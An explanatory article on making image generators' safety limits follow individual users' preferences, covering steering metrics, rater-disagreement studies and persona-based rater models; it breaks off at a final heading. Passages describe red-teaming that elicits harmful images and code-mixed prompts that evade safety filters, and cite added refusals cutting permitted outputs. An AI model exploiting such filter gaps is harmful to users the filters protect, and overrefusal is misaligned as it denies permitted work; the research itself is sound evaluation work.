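# Steering text-to-image models toward users' own safety preferences: methods and limits

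## What it means to steer an image generator's safety behaviour

A text-to-image model, or image generator, is an AI model that produces an image from a written prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and ChatGPT Images. Developers train these models on very large collections of pictures from the web, which include nudity, violence and hateful imagery, so the models can produce such images too. Companies that offer a generator to the public limit what it will produce, and most apply the same limits to every user.

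Steering an image generator's safety behaviour means making its limits depend on a description of what a particular person or group considers harmful. A single set of limits suits some users badly. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a medical educator who needs accurate anatomy that a generic filter may flag as explicit, and a parent who wants a much stricter filter than the generic one. People also disagree about which images are harmful, as *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) found among 637 raters.

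### From noise to picture

The usual kind of image generator in this research is the diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. It learns to do this by practising on spoiled pictures. During training, a program takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much picture and how much noise the mixture contains at step $t$. The model receives the noisy image, the step number and the caption, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the noise the program added.

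The model starts a new picture from pure noise, predicts which part of it does not belong in an image that fits the prompt, removes a little, and repeats. Lei and colleagues used 50 such steps for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 40 for its larger successor, SDXL. The prompt influences every step through a component called cross-attention, which links words to regions of the emerging image. A number called the seed determines the starting noise. The same model, prompt, settings and seed produce the same picture, so users can change one input and see its effect.

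OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers an autoregressive image generator, which builds an image piece by piece, each piece depending on the earlier ones. Methods that change how other generators remove noise do not carry over to it directly, but checks on the prompt or the finished image do.

### Where safety enters, and what the user gets

A company can check the prompt before generation starts, change the generator itself, and check the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes a product that does all three. A language model reads each request and refuses those that violate policy. A separate model, trained to reason about text and images together, then checks everything that goes into the generator, including any picture the user uploaded, and checks the output. OpenAI also filters the training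 data. All the checks are based on OpenAI's own policy.

Some researchers edit a generator's attention layers, its neurons or the part that processes the prompt, so that it can no longer draw a given concept. Others train it on pairs of images to make its output more like the safer image in each pair, or push each denoising step away from unwanted content. Lei and colleagues note that such edits often reduce image quality, especially when engineers erase many concepts at once.

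For the user, an intervention ends in either refusal, where the system returns no image, or suppression, where it returns an image with the objectionable content removed or replaced. Suppose a user enters the prompt "a battlefield surgeon treating an open wound". A refusal would produce an error message, while suppression might produce a surgeon bending over a neatly bandaged soldier. The user can tell from the error message that a rule applied, but may assume that the bandage is just how the model tends to depict such scenes.

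Commercial products differ in which of these they rely on. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) compared Google's Nano Banana Pro with ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Google's system altered prompts to produce safer images, which the report calls "implicit sanitization". ByteDance's either blocked a request or, when a prompt got past the filters, tended to return a highly toxic image. On one benchmark, the report gives safe rates of 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream.

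The mix also varies by subject within one product. OpenAI tested one of its two Images 2.5 models on prompts designed to provoke violations. The system blocked 89.1% of the prompts for sexual content and produced a safe image for 10.4%. For violence and gore, it blocked 16.3% and produced a safe image for 83.1%. Some of those safe images may be safe because the model left the blood out, and others because the prompt failed to provoke any. OpenAI does not separate the two, so the 83.1% is not a suppression rate.

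### Perspectives, profiles and kinds of pluralism

A safety perspective is a person's or group's view of which images are harmful and how harmful they are. For a model to use this view, someone has to describe it in a form the model can take as input. This description, called a profile, may consist of demographic attributes, values, lists of banned and allowed categories, or past ratings. Giving a model an extra input that its output is meant to depend on is called conditioning. If a profile misdescribes its owner, a system may follow it perfectly and still show the person unwelcome images.

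Steerability is the degree to which a system's behaviour changes in the way a stated perspective specifies, and in no other way. The word has a wider sense in research on image generators. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, use it for how well users can guide a model to whatever goal they have. They split a user's disappointment into two gaps: one between the ideal image and the best image the model can produce, and one between that best image and the one the user obtains. To measure the second gap, they showed people an image from a generator and asked them to reproduce it by prompting the same generator. Across ten models, judges rated the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time.

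The split is also useful for diagnosing safety failures. If engineers have removed a generator's ability to draw wounds, it cannot draw the surgeon's wounded patient, however well the system interprets user profiles. If the generator can draw wounds but doesn't do so for a user who allows gore, the fault is in the steering.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways a single model can serve people who disagree. They work mainly with language models but say their definitions extend to images.

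- **Overton pluralism**, after the political term for the range of opinion that the public finds acceptable, means giving all the reasonable answers. For the surgeon prompt, a generator might return a grid of pictures: one with the open wound, one with a bandage, one that shows only the surgeon's face.
- **Steerable pluralism** means giving an answer that faithfully reflects a specified attribute or perspective. A user whose profile bans gore gets the bandage, and a user whose profile allows it gets the wound.
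- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a reference population would. If half of that population would choose the picture with the wound, half of the images show it, whoever is asking.

Steerable pluralism is the relevant kind for an individual user's safety preference, because the Overton grid shows the wound to a user who has banned it, and the distributional generator does so half the time. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also places personalization under steerable pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that someone must then decide which perspectives a model may be steered towards, and they expect some, such as hate speech, to be off limits.

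### Three conditions for successful steering

Steering succeeds when changing the profile changes the image in the direction the profile states and leaves the rest of the image the same. If a generator produces the bandaged soldier for every user, its output doesn't depend on the profile. If it produces the open wound for users who ban gore and the bandage for users who allow it, the output depends on the profile but changes in the wrong direction. If it produces a hospital garden for users who ban gore, it removes the blood but also the surgeon, which the profile didn't call for.

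Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, worked out a way to measure the last two kinds of failure, for language models that rewrite text. They treat the original text, the user's goal and the model's output as points $z_0$, $z^*$ and $\hat{z}$ in a space whose axes are measurable attributes, such as reading difficulty and formality. The error is the line from output to goal. One part of it runs along the requested direction, and the other part lies at right angles to it:

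$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\text{error along the request}}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert} \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\text{error at right angles}}{\lVert \hat{z} - z_0 \rVert}$$

Miscalibration means that the model changed the right thing by too much or too little. Orthogonality captures side effects, changes that nobody requested.

Suppose we score each image in the surgeon example from 0 to 1 for gore and for how clearly it shows a surgeon at work. The unsteered image scores 0.8 for gore and 0.9 for clarity. The user wants to reduce gore to 0.2 without changing anything else, but the system returns an image that scores 0.4 and 0.5. Gore is 0.2 away from the target, and the user asked for a change of 0.6, so miscalibration is 0.2 divided by 0.6, or about 0.33. Clarity also fell by 0.4, out of a total straight-line movement of about 0.57 across the two scores, so orthogonality is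 about 0.71.

Those side effects look severe. Chang and colleagues measured a median orthogonality of 0.718 for Llama-3.3-70B, which performed best on that measure in their main comparison. Larger models were better calibrated. Within the Llama 3.1 family, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Side effects stayed high in larger models, and adding instructions such as "don't change anything else" did not help. For language models, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also reports side effects separately from success on the target.

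This does not prove that image generators behave the same way, but there is reason to expect unintended changes, because a picture has many more attributes than the four that Chang and colleagues scored, and no evaluator can list them all. When Lei and colleagues appended a user's profile to the prompt, the person in the picture began to resemble the person in the profile. Fixing the seed helps to expose such drift, because the images for two profiles then start from identical noise. Their composition may still differ, however, and removing a wound unavoidably changes some of the image around it.

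### Errors in both directions

Over-suppression means removing or refusing content that the stated perspective allows, and under-suppression means showing content that it bans. Both depend on the perspective, so the same image of a bandaged soldier is correct for one user and over-suppressed for another.

Companies already measure a trade-off of this kind against their own policies. When OpenAI (2025) added refusals by the chat model to the existing blocks on its 4o image generator, the score for avoiding unsafe output rose from 0.955 to 0.971, but the score for not refusing permitted requests fell from 0.941 to 0.856. Tightening a single policy for all users reduces unsafe output but increases refusals of permitted requests. A system that can distinguish between users might reduce both errors.

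Suppose 100 users send the surgeon prompt, and 50 of them ban gore while the other 50 allow it. A bloodless picture may still satisfy users who allow gore, depending on what they asked for. This prompt names an open wound, so their picture should contain one. Lei and colleagues apply the same principle in their pass rate, which is the share of images that contain nothing the user bans and still recognisably show whatever the prompt requested and the user allows.

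| Invented generator | Images with gore | Users satisfied | Users satisfied if the two groups' images are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always removes gore | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Always shows gore | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Shows gore at random, half the time | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Follows the profile | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Does the opposite of the profile | 50 | 0 | 100 |

The usual safety measure, Inappropriate Probability (IP), is the share of generated images that an automatic classifier flags as inappropriate. It does not account for who received each image, so a falling IP does not show steering. For example, if 100 users each receive one image, half may want gore shown and half may want it removed. Replacing a generator that always shows gore with one that always removes it cuts the number of gory images from 100 to none. IP falls, but the new generator, which does not use the users'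 profiles, still satisfies only half of them.

The problem arises with real systems. Lei and colleagues trained a generator to read user profiles and reported its IP under five of them. On one test set, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an IP of 0.505. The trained version scored 0.203 under the strictest profile and 0.256 under the most permissive one. More than four-fifths of the drop under the strictest profile therefore also occurred under the most permissive, which bans almost nothing. With SDXL, the equivalent share was about two-fifths (from 0.580 to 0.390 under the permissive profile and 0.096 under the strictest), so the profile could account for much more of the drop. The permissive profile does ban non-consensual content, so part of the drop common to both profiles may be legitimate.

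A profile-swap test checks directly whether the profile affects the output. The evaluator scores the output made for one profile against another profile's boundaries. If the profile does affect the output, the score should fall. In the table, it falls from 100 to 0 for the generator that follows profiles and does not change for the one that always removes gore.

Sorensen and colleagues provide a formal basis. Let $f$ be an objective, such as one user's scoring of images, and $M_f$ the model steered towards it. The model is steerable to a set of objectives if, for every $f$ and every alternative $f'$ in the set,

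$$f(M_f) \geq f(M_{f'})$$

That is, output steered to an objective must score at least as well on that objective as output steered to any other. A generator that ignores profiles meets this definition, because it gives the same output for $f$ and $f'$ and the two scores tie. Vafa and colleagues point out a similar loophole in their own measure, under which a model restricted to a single output would be perfectly steerable. A useful swap test has to check for a clear gap between the two scores and also report how many users the system satisfied under their own profiles.

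A wide gap can still have the wrong cause. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a paper on language models that apply organisations' policies, reports that in one domain, models reached similar output accuracy even though they differed greatly in how faithfully they followed the policy's reasoning. An image generator could similarly react to the word "grandmother" in a profile and overlook the ban on gore. It would still pass a swap test if every grandmother in the test banned gore, so the test needs to include some who allow it.

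## How much people disagree about which images are harmful

Letting users set their own limits only makes sense if they disagree about which images are harmful. For a profile to represent those limits, the disagreements must also be related to the information in it. If two people with identical profiles disagree as often as two people picked at random, a generator that relies on the profile will apply the wrong limits for one of them whenever they disagree.

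The most direct evidence comes from DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), a dataset of 637 people's harm ratings of 1,000 generated images. Rastogi and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in 2025.

### How DIVE collected its ratings

The images come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge whose participants searched for innocent-sounding prompts that made image generators produce harmful images. Each submission had six safety ratings, one from the submitter, who had called it unsafe, and five from policy raters, who are professionals trained in a safety policy. To favor images that people disagree about, Rastogi and colleagues first took those with evenly split ratings and left the unanimous ones until last. All six ratings were "unsafe" for 44% of the original collection but only 5.5% of the final set. Of the 1,000 images selected, 450 concern bias (stereotypes and hate),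 300 are sexually explicit and 250 are violent.

The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, to fill 30 groups of roughly equal size. Each group was one combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories (Black, White, Latinx, South Asian and East Asian). The age bands were 18 to 27 (which the paper labels GenZ), 28 to 43 (Millennial), and 44 or over (GenX). Each person rated about 50 images, shown with their prompts. Each image received about 32 ratings, from members of 20 to 30 groups.

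Raters scored how harmful they found each image, and how harmful they thought other people would find it, from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). They could also answer "unsure", say what kind of harm they saw and leave a comment.

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) presented a first analysis of the dataset a year before DIVE. It called the dataset DICES-T2I, after an earlier collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. The average scores for each group are identical in the two papers, so the 2024 results come from the same ratings and do not replicate DIVE independently.

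### How far apart the groups are

| Raters | Average harm to self (0–4) | Average harm to others (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

The three age bands hardly differ, with averages of 0.96, 0.96 and 0.97 for harm to self.

To measure the gaps between groups, Rastogi and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares each score from one group with each score from another and calculates how often the first is higher. A result of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher. They compared women with men of the same age band and ethnicity, on images about the same topic, and the results averaged 0.55. This means that the woman gave the higher score in about 55% of these matched pairs, counting each tie as half.

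The figure was 0.57 for Black and White raters, the two ethnic groups that differed most, and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest age bands, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. All of these differences are statistically significant, but with nearly 32,000 ratings, a test can detect differences far too small to help set one person's limits.

The gaps shrink when raters judge harm to others instead of themselves. The figure falls from 0.55 to 0.52 for women and men, and from 0.57 to 0.53 for Black and White raters. White raters gave the images an average of 0.77 for harm to themselves but 1.15 for harm to other people, so many who were not bothered by a picture expected that someone else would be. The groups seem to differ more in what disturbs them than in what they recognise as disturbing. A developer who wants to know a user's own preference therefore has to ask about harm to that user, because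 asking about harm in general hides part of the difference. Whether harm to others should override the user's preference is a separate moral question.

Raters' comments show that they also disagree about why an image is harmful. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) read the 5,372 comments that raters left. One image, made from the prompt "A secretary sitting on the table", received 19 marks for sexual content and 18 for stereotyping. Some raters probably ticked both, but many who agreed that the image was harmful disagreed about the reason. Two users whose profiles both ban sexual content may therefore disagree about whether the ban covers this image.

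Raters also disagreed about context. For "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 raters marked the image as violent and four as not harmful. One commenter pointed out that the red was described as paint, while another thought that people who had not read the description would see blood. Other raters found distorted faces frightening and objected to them, although no harm category covered them. Wang and colleagues counted 233 mentions of fear, more than of any other emotion, and the second-largest share of these concerned images that raters had marked as not harmful. However, the comments over-represent talkative raters, because a third of the participants left none and 14% left more than 20 each.

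### Agreement within a group

An average difference between groups does not tell us whether the members of a group agree with each other. Rastogi and colleagues measured agreement with inter-rater reliability, using a standard coefficient developed by the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed among people who rated the same image, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the scores were assigned to images at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. DIVE's overall figure is 0.24, so its raters disagreed about 76% as much as randomly assigned scores would.

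Choosing contested images lowered this number, and a set with more clearly harmful and clearly harmless images would have scored higher. But low agreement is common in this kind of work. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) lists the same value, 0.24, for a dataset of text-safety ratings, 0.27 for the toxicity of online comments, and 0.44 for politeness.

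To find out whether people agree more with members of their own group than with outsiders, the DIVE researchers used the Group Association Index (GAI):

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and everyone else}}$$

An index of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than they agree with outsiders. The calculation uses the higher of each rater's two harm scores. For Black raters aged 18 to 27, it gives

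$$\text{GAI} = \frac{0.3259}{0.2353} \approx 1.38$$

This is the highest value in the study. A few others, rounded, show how much the index varies:

| Group | Agreement within | Agreement with others | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 18 to 27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| Black, 28 to 43 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| Black, 44 or over | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.06 |
| All Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| White women | 0.29 | 0.26 | 1.14 |
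| All women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| East Asian, 44 or over | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

A group's index can be high because its members agree unusually often with each other or unusually little with everyone else. The 2024 analysis by Rastogi and colleagues found both among Black raters. As a whole, Black raters agreed with each other about as much as members of other groups did, but they agreed less with outsiders. Within the two younger age bands, however, Black raters had high internal agreement, which an analysis of only "Black raters" or only "raters under 28" would have missed. Older East Asian raters had an index below 1, meaning they agreed more with outsiders than with each other.

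Rastogi and colleagues conclude that intersections of demographic attributes are more cohesive than broad groups, but their tables support this only for some intersections. They computed the index for 41 groupings, and only three remained significant after correction for multiple testing: Black raters as a whole and the two younger groups of Black raters. Of the 15 combinations of age and ethnicity, five have an index below 1. The tables also don't cover combinations of more than two attributes. Each of the 30 groups defined by all the attributes supplied only about one rating per image, so two members of the same group rarely judged the same image.

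### Which images each group would flag

Companies often collect only three to five ratings per image and average them. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this process to see how the choice of raters affects the result. For each image, they drew five ratings from one demographic group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and checked whether each average passed a threshold for "unsafe". They repeated this 100 times and counted the images for which the same set's average passed the threshold, and the other's did not, in at least half of the runs.

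Women flagged most of the images that men flagged, plus 9 to 14 in each category that men did not. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images in the bias category that the remaining raters did not, and non-White raters flagged 17 bias images that White raters did not. Age made little difference for explicit and violent images, but the youngest raters flagged more images for bias.

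A group's strictness therefore depends on what the picture shows. South Asian raters also flagged violent and explicit images that others passed, while Black raters flagged violent ones. A profile with a single setting from lenient to strict could not represent this. However, these differences involve few images. Even 28 is only about 6% of the 450 images in the bias category, and the collection was chosen for disagreement.

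### What a demographic profile can predict

The case for considering demographics is strongest when one decision applies to many people. Black raters' average harm-to-self score was more than 50% higher than White raters', and the difference persisted when the researchers matched raters on age and gender. A company that set one policy using ratings from a mostly White pool would allow some images that a differently composed pool would flag, and this would repeatedly affect the same users.

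Predicting what one person wants is harder. Even in DIVE's most cohesive group, agreement was 0.33, so members disagreed about two-thirds as much as they would by chance. If a generator gave every young Black user the average setting for young Black users, that setting would be wrong for many of them. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's characteristics from a group average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) applies the term to 5,002 people's ratings of online comments, and argues that sociodemographics don't fully explain the variation in such ratings.

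*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement about the harmfulness of text prompts. In the study, 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also provided demographic data and completed questionnaires on values, morality and empathy. These personal traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Letting the effect of one trait depend on another, so that education could matter more for people with certain values, raised the figure to 6.9%. In a separate model, features of the prompts, such as whether they involved self-harm or crime, explained 27.3%.

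The comparison somewhat understates the importance of the traits. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from harmless to very harmful, so most of the variation was bound to come from the prompts, and raters' traits could not have explained it. The result is still sobering, because the traits included measures of values as well as demographics. Men gave lower harm ratings than women, as in DIVE. Race and ethnicity, which separated DIVE's raters most, were not a significant predictor by themselves. The difference may be due to DIVE's many images about racial and national stereotypes.

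Traits were more informative when Li and colleagues related them to particular kinds of content. People who leaned towards authority and power rather than universalism and benevolence gave more weight to sexual content and less to harm to children. The effects were small, but like DIVE's simulations, they suggest that knowing how someone feels about a subject is more useful than knowing how sensitive that person is overall.

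Attitudes may also be a better guide than group membership. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tests how much sociodemographic groups can explain polarization in ratings of toxicity and hate speech. When people were grouped by their opinions on toxicity or by religion, the polarization attributable to groups grew steadily as the groups lay further apart. A system could ask for such opinions in a user's profile. Li and colleagues also found that safety models predicted harm ratings better when adapted to individual raters' judgements, though with considerable room for improvement. A system can use demographic attributes to make a first guess about a new user, but on this evidence it should be ready to drop that guess as soon as the user says something more specific.

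### What existing classifiers and policy raters miss

Current systems rely on trained reviewers and automatic classifiers, and Rastogi and colleagues compared both with DIVE's raters. They took the majority verdict of the five policy raters and ran two classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, on the same images. Their reference was the plurality score, the score DIVE's raters gave an image most often, again taking the higher of each person's two answers.

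The policy raters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 all had high miss rates on bias images, passing many that DIVE's raters had scored as harmful. The policy raters and LlavaGuard had lower miss rates on explicit and violent images, while ShieldGemma 2 had a lower rate only on explicit ones. All three rated 307 of the 450 bias images (68%) as safe, compared with 38% of the explicit images and 35% of the violent ones. Only 16 bias images were rated unsafe by all three.

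Some of this follows from how the classifier and the dataset were made. By default, ShieldGemma 2 scores images for violence, sexual content and dangerous content. It has no rule against stereotypes, so it can pass a stereotyped picture while applying its rules correctly. The selection of images also makes the policy raters look worse. Their majority verdict was "unsafe" for about half of the original collection but only 24% of the images in DIVE, because the researchers favoured images on which the raters disagreed with the submitter. DIVE therefore cannot be used to estimate how often policy raters miss harmful images in general. The contrast between bias and the other categories is more informative, because the researchers applied the same order of selection within every category.

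A more varied pool of raters can be stricter about some images and more lenient about others. In their 2024 analysis, Rastogi and colleagues reported that 25% of the images were safe according to most policy raters but unsafe according to the wider pool. For some violent images, the policy raters were stricter. In the earlier dataset of chatbot conversations, the experts were stricter overall. The researchers do not claim to know why the pattern reversed, but they note that pictures are more ambiguous than text. For example, viewers may disagree about whether a picture shows an Asian man, whereas a sentence can say so explicitly.

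### Who took part, and who did not

DIVE's raters all lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had at least a technical or community college education. They had also told Prolific they were willing to take part in studies with harmful content. This condition was ethically necessary, but it probably excluded many people who would want the strictest settings. The education requirement may have excluded others, since more educated people gave lower harm ratings in PluriHarms. The users of an image generator therefore probably hold a wider range of views than DIVE's raters.

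The study's ethnic categories are coarse. "South Asian" includes people whom Prolific lists as Southeast Asian, and "East Asian" includes those it lists as Middle Eastern, which may be one reason why the East Asian category showed so little internal agreement. The study recruited only men and women, counting trans men and trans women in those groups, so it has no separate results for transgender or non-binary people. Those results might well differ. In the one toxicity dataset with the relevant information, *Are we chasing ghosts?* reports the highest polarization among transgender annotators, although there were few of them.

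DIVE's prompts are also unusual. People wrote them to provoke failures, and the prompts mention women and girls nearly twice as often as men and boys but rarely mention wealth, old age or disability. Raters always saw the prompt with the picture, so the DIVE ratings cannot show how they would have judged the picture alone.

### Objections from Ghana, Nigeria and India

A larger sample from the same two countries would still miss objections that people there rarely have. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Cape Coast (Ghana), Kano (Nigeria), and Mangalore and Phagwara (India). After workshops on AI safety, students wrote prompts designed to make image generators fail, a practice known as red teaming. They picked the images they considered harmful from grids of 12 and explained what was wrong with them. The resulting dataset, PLACES, contains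 26,139 prompt-image pairs.

Many of the objections concern things that an American or British reviewer would probably not notice. Participants from India objected to images of people wearing sandals in a temple and of a monitor lizard inside a house, which one of them described as a very bad sign. A participant in Ghana flagged an image of a man waving with his left hand, which the community frowns upon. Students at a workshop in Nigeria called a picture of a cat's eye harmful because of its association with witchcraft. Rastogi and colleagues call this mismatch between standard harm categories and local moral boundaries "normative dissonance". Users could not express any of these objections in a profile that offers only nudity, gore and hate as categories.

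Other complaints were about what the generators could not draw. The Ewe are an ethnic group in Ghana, but a model prompted for an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery showed a White man operating on a sheep. The Hindu goddess Saraswati appeared with a guitar instead of her traditional instrument, the veena. A profile alone cannot help in these cases, because removing the guitar does not produce a veena.

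Existing safety checks matched the participants' judgments poorly. ShieldGemma 2 rated 55.5% of the submitted images as safe, including 85% of those that participants had labelled sexually explicit, even though it has a rule for sexual content. This may be because the students used the label for milder images than the classifier's developers had in mind, but the study did not test this.

The researchers also tested prompts that mix English with another language, such as one about serving raw pork in a "masjid", a word for mosque. A version of ShieldGemma that checks prompts passed 39% of the mixed prompts whose English translations it rated unsafe, which the researchers see as a way around safety filters. However, errors in the other direction were nearly as common. When translated into English, 2.1% of all the prompts tested went from safe to unsafe, and 1.6% went from unsafe to safe. For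 Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, the figures were even closer, at 5.3% and 5.0%. The checks therefore seem more erratic than consistently lenient for people who write this way.

PLACES does not show how common these views are. Participants submitted images they considered harmful, and their supervisors checked the submissions, but no larger group of local people rated the same images. All the participants were students, probably younger and more exposed to Western media than their neighbours, and the training materials were in English. The participants used older generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Imagen 2, so newer models may not make some of the mistakes they found.

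## Asking a model to judge images as a given group would

Asking people to rate every image is expensive. Rastogi and colleagues paid each DIVE rater $22.50 to rate about 50 images. With around 32 ratings per image, that comes to roughly $14 an image, and no company could pay that for every image its generator produces. A rater model would be much cheaper. It takes an image and a description of a safety perspective, and estimates the harm score that people with that perspective would give.

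An accurate rater model could serve as a safety filter that blocks images a particular user would find harmful. It could also help train a generator. The generator would make two images from one prompt, the rater model would pick the one that a given group would find less harmful, and training would make the generator more likely to produce similar images. Developers could do this for any perspective they can describe, without recruiting new raters each time. But any mistakes in the rater model would carry over into the filter or the generator.

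### Persona prompts for DIVE's 30 groups

Rastogi and colleagues tried a simple way to build a rater model. They used a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a member of a given group would. All 1,000 images already existed, so the persona could change only the model's scores and did not steer an image generator.

The model was a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that accepts images and text. For each image, the researchers gave the model the original prompt and asked for a harm score from 0 to 4, followed by its reasoning. They wrote three versions of the instructions. The first had no demographic information. The second told the model to take the perspective of one of DIVE's 30 groups, such as Latinx women aged 28 to 43. The third gave the same persona and some example ratings.

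To compare the model's scores with those of each group, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the images. It looks at every possible pair of images. A pair is concordant if the group and the model give the higher score to the same image, and discordant if they give it to different ones. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs and $N$ pairs in total,

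$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N}$$

Suppose a group scores four images 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the model scores them 0, 2, 1 and 4. The model ranks five of the six possible pairs in the same order as the group and reverses the two middle images, so tau is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated scores give about 0.

On a five-point scale, many images get the same score. The researchers therefore used a variant called tau-b, which adjusts for ties:

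$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_h)(N - T_m)}}$$

Here $T_h$ is the number of pairs that the people scored equally, and $T_m$ is the number that the model scored equally. If the model in the example gives both middle images a score of 2, there are five concordant pairs and one tie, so tau-b is $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5}$, or about 0.91.

| Human raters | No demographics | Persona | Persona and examples |
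|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.021 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Women | 0.028 | 0.243 | 0.242 |
| 18 to 27 | 0.026 | 0.252 | 0.245 |
| 28 to 43 | 0.023 | 0.229 | 0.226 |
| 44 or over | 0.024 | 0.216 | 0.225 |
| Black | 0.009 | 0.217 | 0.209 |
| East Asian | 0.033 | 0.225 | 0.210 |
| Latinx | 0.019 | 0.247 | 0.252 |
| South Asian | 0.032 | 0.240 | 0.252 |
| White | 0.029 | 0.235 | 0.236 |

The average tau was 0.024 without demographic information and 0.23 with it, and the examples added almost nothing. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.23 would mean that the model ordered about 62% of the pairs as the group did, and 0.024 would mean about 51%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that the model's ability to simulate human ratings is low overall.

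It is hard to judge how low the model's tau scores are, because even a perfect rater model could not reach 1. Each of the 30 groups supplied only about one rating per image, so the model was in effect predicting one person's answer. The groups also rank the images differently. When Rastogi and colleagues calculated tau between every pair of human groups, Black men aged 44 or over agreed least with the others on average, and South Asian women aged 18 to 27 agreed most. It would be fairer to compare the model with those human figures than with a perfect score.

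### Other explanations for the improvement

The score without demographics is suspiciously close to zero. DIVE's images include graphic violence as well as scenes that most people found harmless, and a model should be able to tell these apart to some extent without a persona. The prompts that Rastogi and colleagues published in July 2025 suggest why it did not. Both persona versions define 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe, while the version without demographics gives the range from 0 to 4 without defining the numbers. A small model could easily use an undefined scale erratically, so the definitions, rather than the persona, may have produced some or all of the improvement. A fairer baseline would define the scale without naming a group.

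Missing scores could have had a similar effect. The researchers' program recorded −1 for any reply without a score in the required format. The researchers do not report how often this happened with each version, or whether they included these values in the correlation. If they included them, an image that the model declined to score would have counted as safer than a perfectly safe one. A model may well decline more often when asked for its own opinion of a disturbing picture than when asked for somebody else's.

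Tau rose by 0.19 to 0.23 for all ten sets of raters, but a prompt that only made the model a better judge of harm in general would produce much the same result, because the groups agree about many images. The table compares each persona only with its own group, so it does not show whether the model captured views specific to that group. The researchers could test this by swapping profiles, for example by comparing the scores for the Latinx woman persona with the ratings of White men and checking whether the fit gets worse.

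Tau also doesn't measure how strict a persona is, so it can't be used to check whether a model reproduces the gap between Black and White raters' average scores, as a good rater model should. If a persona raised every score by one point, the order of the images and tau would stay the same, but a filter that blocks everything above a fixed score would remove many more images. Anyone using these personas in a filter would have to check the scores as well as their order.

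The examples may have failed because each consisted of only an image prompt and a score, without the image. In the published version, "a tea farmer" has a score of 3 and "beautiful secretary" a 4. Most of DIVE's prompts sound innocent by design, and the harm is in the image, so the model could not have learned from these examples what the rater objected to. The result is weak evidence about whether past ratings would help a model that could see the images.

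Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, discuss how to tell whether a persona has moved a model towards a group's views or merely away from its usual answers. They propose the measure

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_g, P_H^g)$$

where $D$ is the distance between two sets of answers, $P_H^g$ the answers of the real group $g$, $P_0$ the model's answers without a persona and $P_g$ its answers with one. A positive value means that the persona brought the model closer to the group. An equivalent test on DIVE would come out positive, but it would credit the persona with any improvement that came from explaining the scale.

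Their suggestion to include questions on which the groups hardly differ would be more useful here. On those questions, a faithful persona should barely change the model's answers. Raters in DIVE's three age bands gave almost identical average ratings, so changing only the persona's age should leave the model's average score almost the same. If the score changed a lot, the model would be applying a stereotype about age.

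### One persona, one answer

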